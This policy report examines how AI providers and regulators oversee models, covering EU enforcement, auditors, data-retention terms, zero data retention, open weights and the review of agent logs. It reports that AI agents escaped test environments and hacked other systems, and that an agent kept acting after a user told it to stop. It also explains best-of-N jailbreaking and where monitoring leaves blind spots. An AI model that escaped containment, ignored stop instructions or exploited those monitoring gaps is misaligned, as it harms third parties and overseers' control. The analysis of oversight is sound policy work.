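METR and the others have access because the companies invited them, but the European Commission doesn't need an invitation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

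The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models.

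The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes. If they are right, the strongest regulator in the field could inspect the models that companies sell but not the more powerful ones they keep for internal use. However, the agents reached other people's systems, which makes it harder to describe the tests as purely internal.

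### Who pays, and who sends the invitation

People who distrust audits often object first to how auditors are paid. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform chooses and pays the firm that audits it, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The same is true of certification bodies and of the auditors in New York.

Companies have long chosen and paid the auditors of their accounts, with rules on independence and legal liability to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors paid this way do sometimes report problems, as they did in the negative opinions from the first European round. It would be sensible for the regulator to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the company, so that the auditor would not need to please the company.

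METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. It still depends on those companies, because one that dislikes its findings can stop giving it access. An evaluator in that position may not soften its conclusions, but it has reason to avoid some disputes. A legal right of access would remove this problem better than any rule about payment.

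A UK House of Commons committee found that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access and that developers judge whether their own models meet their own safety thresholds, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a regulator that can demand independent verification of safety claims and halt risky training.

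### How much a small team can cover

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also criticized the arrangement's scope, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers with an employee's access also get the overwhelming number of documents an employee does.

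A small team will leave a lot unread. But examiners don't have to read everything if they can choose what to sample, just as moderation teams don't have to re-decide every post. A small team can more easily prove that monitoring has gaps than that it has none. Two people showed in three weeks that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps, but finding none in that time would have been weak evidence that there were none.

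The other examinations are narrow by design, so extra staff would not broaden them. An auditor who is only allowed to compute impact ratios, for example, will not find out that a hiring tool ignores everyone who has changed career.

### Secrets and the people allowed to see them

Anthropic's redactions have become a political issue. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument has merit, since a faster race is the danger METR was measuring, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, as the company has rivals and shares to sell.

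Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026) wrote that the omitted information was highly sensitive commercially, and that the difficulty of verifying METR's work was a trade-off Anthropic continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that commercial secrets might have to remain unpublished, but saw no reason not to share them with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

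Byrne's argument is stronger. The Digital Services Act already lets a company remove confidential passages from the audit report it publishes, but requires it to give the Commission the full text and its reasons for the removals. McCandlish's objection about a roadmap applies to publication, and much less to disclosure to a handful of officials.

Sharing secrets more widely carries a risk. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A committee of MPs may well be an easier target than a specialist organisation, so it would need secure arrangements before reading a report containing such secrets.

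### Whether anything follows from a finding

An audit changes little if the company can ignore it. A New York employer can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the hiring tool, and a platform can respond to an auditor's recommendation by explaining why it disagrees. Anthropic voluntarily revised its February report after METR criticized it.

A published finding can still help by giving other people something to act on. Reporters, investors and MPs took up METR's work within a month, and rejected applicants could take a published ratio of 0.75 to a lawyer. Publication works best when the company cares about its reputation or is about to sell shares, and works badly on a company like Chub AI, which had left Australia before eSafety published anything.

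Penalties have more effect than audits, but regulators have mostly imposed them after their own investigations. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over the design of its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. It opened the case in 2023, before X had been audited under the Act. Regulators could give audits more effect by treating a negative conclusion as a reason to investigate and setting a deadline for deciding whether to do so. New York's enforcement department could begin with the 17 companies the comptroller has identified.

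## What review does not reach

Auditors and a provider's own reviewers can check only records that exist and that they are allowed to open. They cannot read conversations that the company has deleted or promised not to read, or those that take place on a user's own computer. Reviewers could open other stored conversations, but nobody has the time or speaks the language. These gaps are separate from the threats that a classifier scores too low, which a random sample could in principle find.

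### What the companies store

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them within 30 days unless it needs them for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for deleted Claude chats. If a user deletes his chats and attacks someone two months later, the provider probably can't read them unless a system flagged them at the time.

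The table gives each service's usual published terms, which business contracts can change.

| Service | What the company stores | How long | Who may read it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Chats and files | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Staff and contractors | Safety, and better answers unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI API | Prompts, answers, classifier results | Up to 30 days | Staff and contractors | Investigating abuse, technical support, legal duties |
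| Claude, personal accounts | Chats | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years | Designated safety staff | Enforcing the rules; other uses with consent |
| Claude API | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days; flagged ones up to 2 years | For the strongest models, a few approved reviewers | Checking flagged material |
| Gemini, personal accounts | Chats, uploads, device data | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity off; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Google staff and outside reviewers | Safety, and better answers if activity is on |
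| Gemini in Google Workspace | Prompts and answers | Mostly set by the employer, from 3 months up | Nobody at Google without permission | None by default |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts that classifiers find suspicious | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Investigating abuse |
| Microsoft Copilot, personal accounts | Conversations and files | 18 months by default | Trained reviewers, some outside researchers | Safety and quality |
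| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | A sample of prompts and answers, after signs of abuse | Not stated | Authorised Microsoft employees | Investigating abuse |

Companies keep some material longer because a person or a classifier has singled it out, as Google does with reviewed Gemini chats. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, the company could still have a score for violent content but no longer have the text showing that it came from a chapter of a novel.

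Work accounts get much less human review. Google says people don't review Google Workspace customers' content without permission, and Microsoft has opted its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, out of human review for abuse. OpenAI staff may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover chats with the user's permission or where the law requires it, according to a guide by the privacy software company Usercentrics. If a man writes about hurting his boss from his work account, the provider's staff are therefore less likely to read it. His employer may have logs, but few employers have anyone trained to assess a threat.

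The published terms also change, sometimes without explanation. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a February 2025 post on Microsoft's help forum, a customer (Simon, 2025) pointed out that the company had dropped a sentence about storing all prompts for up to 30 days and asked whether the rule still applied. The 18-month figure for Copilot comes from a Microsoft page that now covers only versions older than the August 2026 update. Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In 2025 a court order in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI made the company keep chats for several months that it would otherwise have deleted.

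### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider stores nothing after processing a request. Only approved business customers get it. It has never covered personal ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Even for approved customers, Anthropic may keep data to comply with the law or combat misuse, according to its *API and data retention*, and OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse so that a person can review it.

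When requests are not stored, classifiers still check each one as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare them afterwards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance, 300 of them give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Anyone comparing the stored requests would see the attack immediately, but a system that judges each request alone may find nothing unusual in the one that worked.

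For this reason Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5. It would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. By default, no employee could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged material, and a log they could not alter would record each access.

Many businesses objected, particularly in regulated industries. Some may not show privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports to outsiders, however carefully the outsiders handle them. OpenAI saw an opening. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. About two weeks later Anthropic eased its own rule, as Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*,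 reported. Its replacement is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and the two systems are much alike:

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
2. Software looks for patterns across related requests over time.
3. If it finds one, the customer gets an alert and can examine the conversations behind it.

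OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems differ in what happens after a flag. OpenAI also receives the category and severity of the alert, and can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. Nobody at OpenAI sees the content unless the customer shares it, for instance to appeal, so a customer could lose access because of a label that no one at OpenAI can check. Anthropic's system is meant to send flags to the customer and leave the human review to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a person still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

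Having the customer's own staff review alerts works well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen API key, since a customer such as a bank wants to catch both. But if the customer is the culprit, such as a front company set up to develop malware, it would receive the alerts about its own misuse. The provider's approval process is the main defence against this. As a second defence, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention on particular models from a customer to investigate severe risks, after which its staff may read what the classifiers flag. However, it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a guilty customer time to stop.

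Anthropic plans to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible customers may in the meantime use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their internal applications. By its own reasoning, Anthropic is less able to detect attacks spread over many requests on those accounts. It can withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses it.

### Other companies' clouds and apps

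Many customers use a model through a company that didn't build it. When a business uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, its prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, according to Microsoft. Microsoft handles any investigation. Its software may select and store a sample of them after signs of abuse, and a Microsoft reviewer needs a manager's approval to read it. Customers can apply to switch off this storage and human review, but Microsoft may ask them to turn both back on if its software keeps detecting abuse.

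Google stores prompts to most of its own models only if a classifier flags them as suspicious, and customers with a negotiated contract called a Master Agreement are exempt by default. The exemption matters most for a version of Gemini 4 Argon that is more permissive about cybersecurity. Google keeps logs of its use for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment and analyses them with software, but has no right to let a person read them if the customer has a Master Agreement.

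The terms for Claude on Google's cloud show how hard it can be for a customer to work out who sees its data. Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud, while Google says that customers who want Fable 5 must enable sharing that data with Anthropic. Both may be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs there, but a customer such as a hospital would want to know whether it does.

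Providers may also be unable to identify people who use their models through an app. A homework app may send a million pupils' questions to OpenAI through one business account. OpenAI can see the questions but may know nothing about who asked them, because developers do not have to attach a user identifier. If one pupil writes that he will bring a gun to school, OpenAI might flag the message but have no name to give the police. It would have to ask the app's developer. OpenAI holds the developer responsible for its users' conduct, but the developer may be two people with no safety staff. Resold accounts create the same problem, except that the reseller hides its customers on purpose.

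### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Prompts then stay on the user's computer, so the developer has no traffic to scan and no account to close. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with modest technical skill can weaken those refusals with further training.

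Publishing a model is also irreversible. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5, the company could comply within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled or supplied. A similar order would not disable copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Many people use these models through websites that host them, and a host can check conversations as any provider can. OpenAI made its two freely available moderation models partly for such hosts. Each host decides whether to use them, and some do little. Chub AI, a companion service, told the Australian regulator that it did not check its models' outputs.

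Oversight of models that people run at home has to happen before release, by testing what a model can do and deciding whether to publish it. After release, the evidence of misuse is on a private computer, where the police can find it only if they have another reason to look.

### Encrypted services

Encryption can keep a provider from reading material that it stores. Google Workspace customers can encrypt files before they reach Google, using keys that Google does not have. No Google employee or system, including Gemini, can then open them, so a lawyer who encrypts a contract this way can't ask Gemini to summarise it.

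An encrypted messaging service can pass on a message without reading it, but a chatbot must process a question in readable form to answer it, so the service has to decrypt the message somewhere. It can do so on the user's device, which limits the size of the model, or inside sealed hardware designed so that the operator's staff cannot look in. Classifiers could also run inside that hardware. Human reviewers could read conversations only if the system released flagged ones, and users would then have to trust whoever decides what counts as flagged.

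### Analysis without reading

Providers can also learn how people use a service without showing staff the conversations. In Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, a model first notes a few features of each conversation, such as its subject and language. Software then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system drops groups with too few accounts and checks what remains for private information before staff see the summaries.

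Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects it already knew, and the system reproduced the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. Clio once revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Anthropic uses tools derived from this work to filter sensitive data out of the chats it trains on.

The rule that drops small groups protects privacy, but it also hides rare dangers. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 accounts and 100 people are planning attacks. They are too few to form their own group, so their conversations either disappear from the results or end up inside a larger group. If that group is titled "writing violent fiction", for example, staff reading its summary would have no reason to worry.

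Clio's summaries also depend on a model's interpretation of the conversations. If the model mistakes a delusion for a physics lesson, the summary will repeat the mistake. People can check for such errors only by reading some of the original conversations, which Clio was built to avoid. Clio is best at showing that a kind of use is growing or that a classifier keeps flagging something harmless, but its summaries are not good evidence that a particular harm is absent.

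### Languages with few reviewers

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many moderators they have for each language, and these counts show how few some languages can have. In its first count, in autumn 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German and one in Dutch, a language with more than 20 million speakers. A company with one Dutch-speaking moderator can't cover nights and holidays or measure how often two reviewers agree. The figures are three years old, and platforms have changed their staffing since.

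Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for ChatGPT, which is exempt from the count. Language also affects the earlier stages. The classifiers that Steven Adler ran on Allan Brooks's transcripts, for instance, worked only on English. A user in the same state as Brooks who wrote in Maltese might not trigger a flag, and if he did, the reviewer might have to read a machine translation. Translation usually preserves a plain threat, but it can lose the irony or slang that often distinguishes a joke from a plan.

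This gap is cheap to close. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time staff, allowing for holidays. Five people for each of the EU's 24 official languages would be 120 people, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Without round-the-clock cover, OpenAI would find it hard to meet its aim of alerting parents within an hour for a Finnish teenager at two in the morning.

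### Agent runs too long to read

An AI agent that works for hours leaves a record of its reasoning, commands and results. If one run produces 300,000 words, a person would need 20 hours to read the record at 250 words a minute. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would need 2,500 full-time readers, and nearly all of what they read would be ordinary programming.

Models do most of this reading. Automated review is the default for the data Anthropic keeps on its strongest models, and people review it when something is flagged. OpenAI wants its new system to look across related interactions, partly because an agent may go on acting after the user has told it to stop. The companies' terms set out who may read the records but not how many anyone reads, so outsiders can't tell what share a person has checked.

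In the example, if a model marked passages in ten of the 1,000 runs and a person spent ten minutes on each run's passages, the review would take less than two hours. But the person would see only those passages. To check whether the model missed problems, someone would have to read unmarked runs in full. Reading thirty would take 600 hours, and even if all thirty were clean, up to about 10% of the rest could still contain a problem.

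Getting someone to read the records is a bigger obstacle here than storing them. By default, Anthropic stores business customers' transcripts from Claude Code and its office counterpart, Cowork, for six years when the sessions run on employees' own machines. An employer could search them after something has gone wrong, but whether anyone reads them before then depends on the employer.

### Which gaps to close

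Privacy advocates regard several of these gaps as protections, including a provider's inability to read a hospital's prompts. People confide in chatbots, and a stored conversation can leak, end up in a court case or reach readers the user never expected, such as Project Lily's contractors.

Safety staff reply that some attacks cannot be detected without stored data, and that the victims did not agree to the trade-off. Their argument is good when it comes to hacking and biological weapons, where one successful attack could harm many people and the preparation may be spread over weeks.

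The families of victims see a failure to act, and most of the cases they point to did not involve missing data. OpenAI's reviewers had read the conversations that got Jesse Van Rootselaar banned, and Allan Brooks asked the company to read his. These cases give little support to reading more people's chats. But the evidence is biased, because the public would probably never find out if zero data retention or deletion had hidden a warning.

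More money would close the language gap and much of the gap in agent records, because companies already hold most of those records. It would also pay for someone at the support desk who can pass on a report like Brooks's. Money would partly solve the problem of detecting patterns in zero-retention accounts, now that software can examine logs in the customer's own storage, but an independent person would have to see the content to check the result.

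The other gaps can be closed only by collecting or reading more data. Finding out what an attacker wrote months ago means keeping everyone's deleted chats for longer. Identifying the pupil behind the homework app means passing on the identities of a million others, and reviewing encrypted material means scanning it before the user encrypts it. In the invented service with 100 threats among 10 million conversations a day, keeping everything for an extra month would preserve about 100,000 harmless conversations for each threat. That is harder to justify for ordinary chats than for the few models that could help someone attack a power grid. Keeping a month of logs for only those models is roughly the limit Anthropic set in June, before its customers objected.
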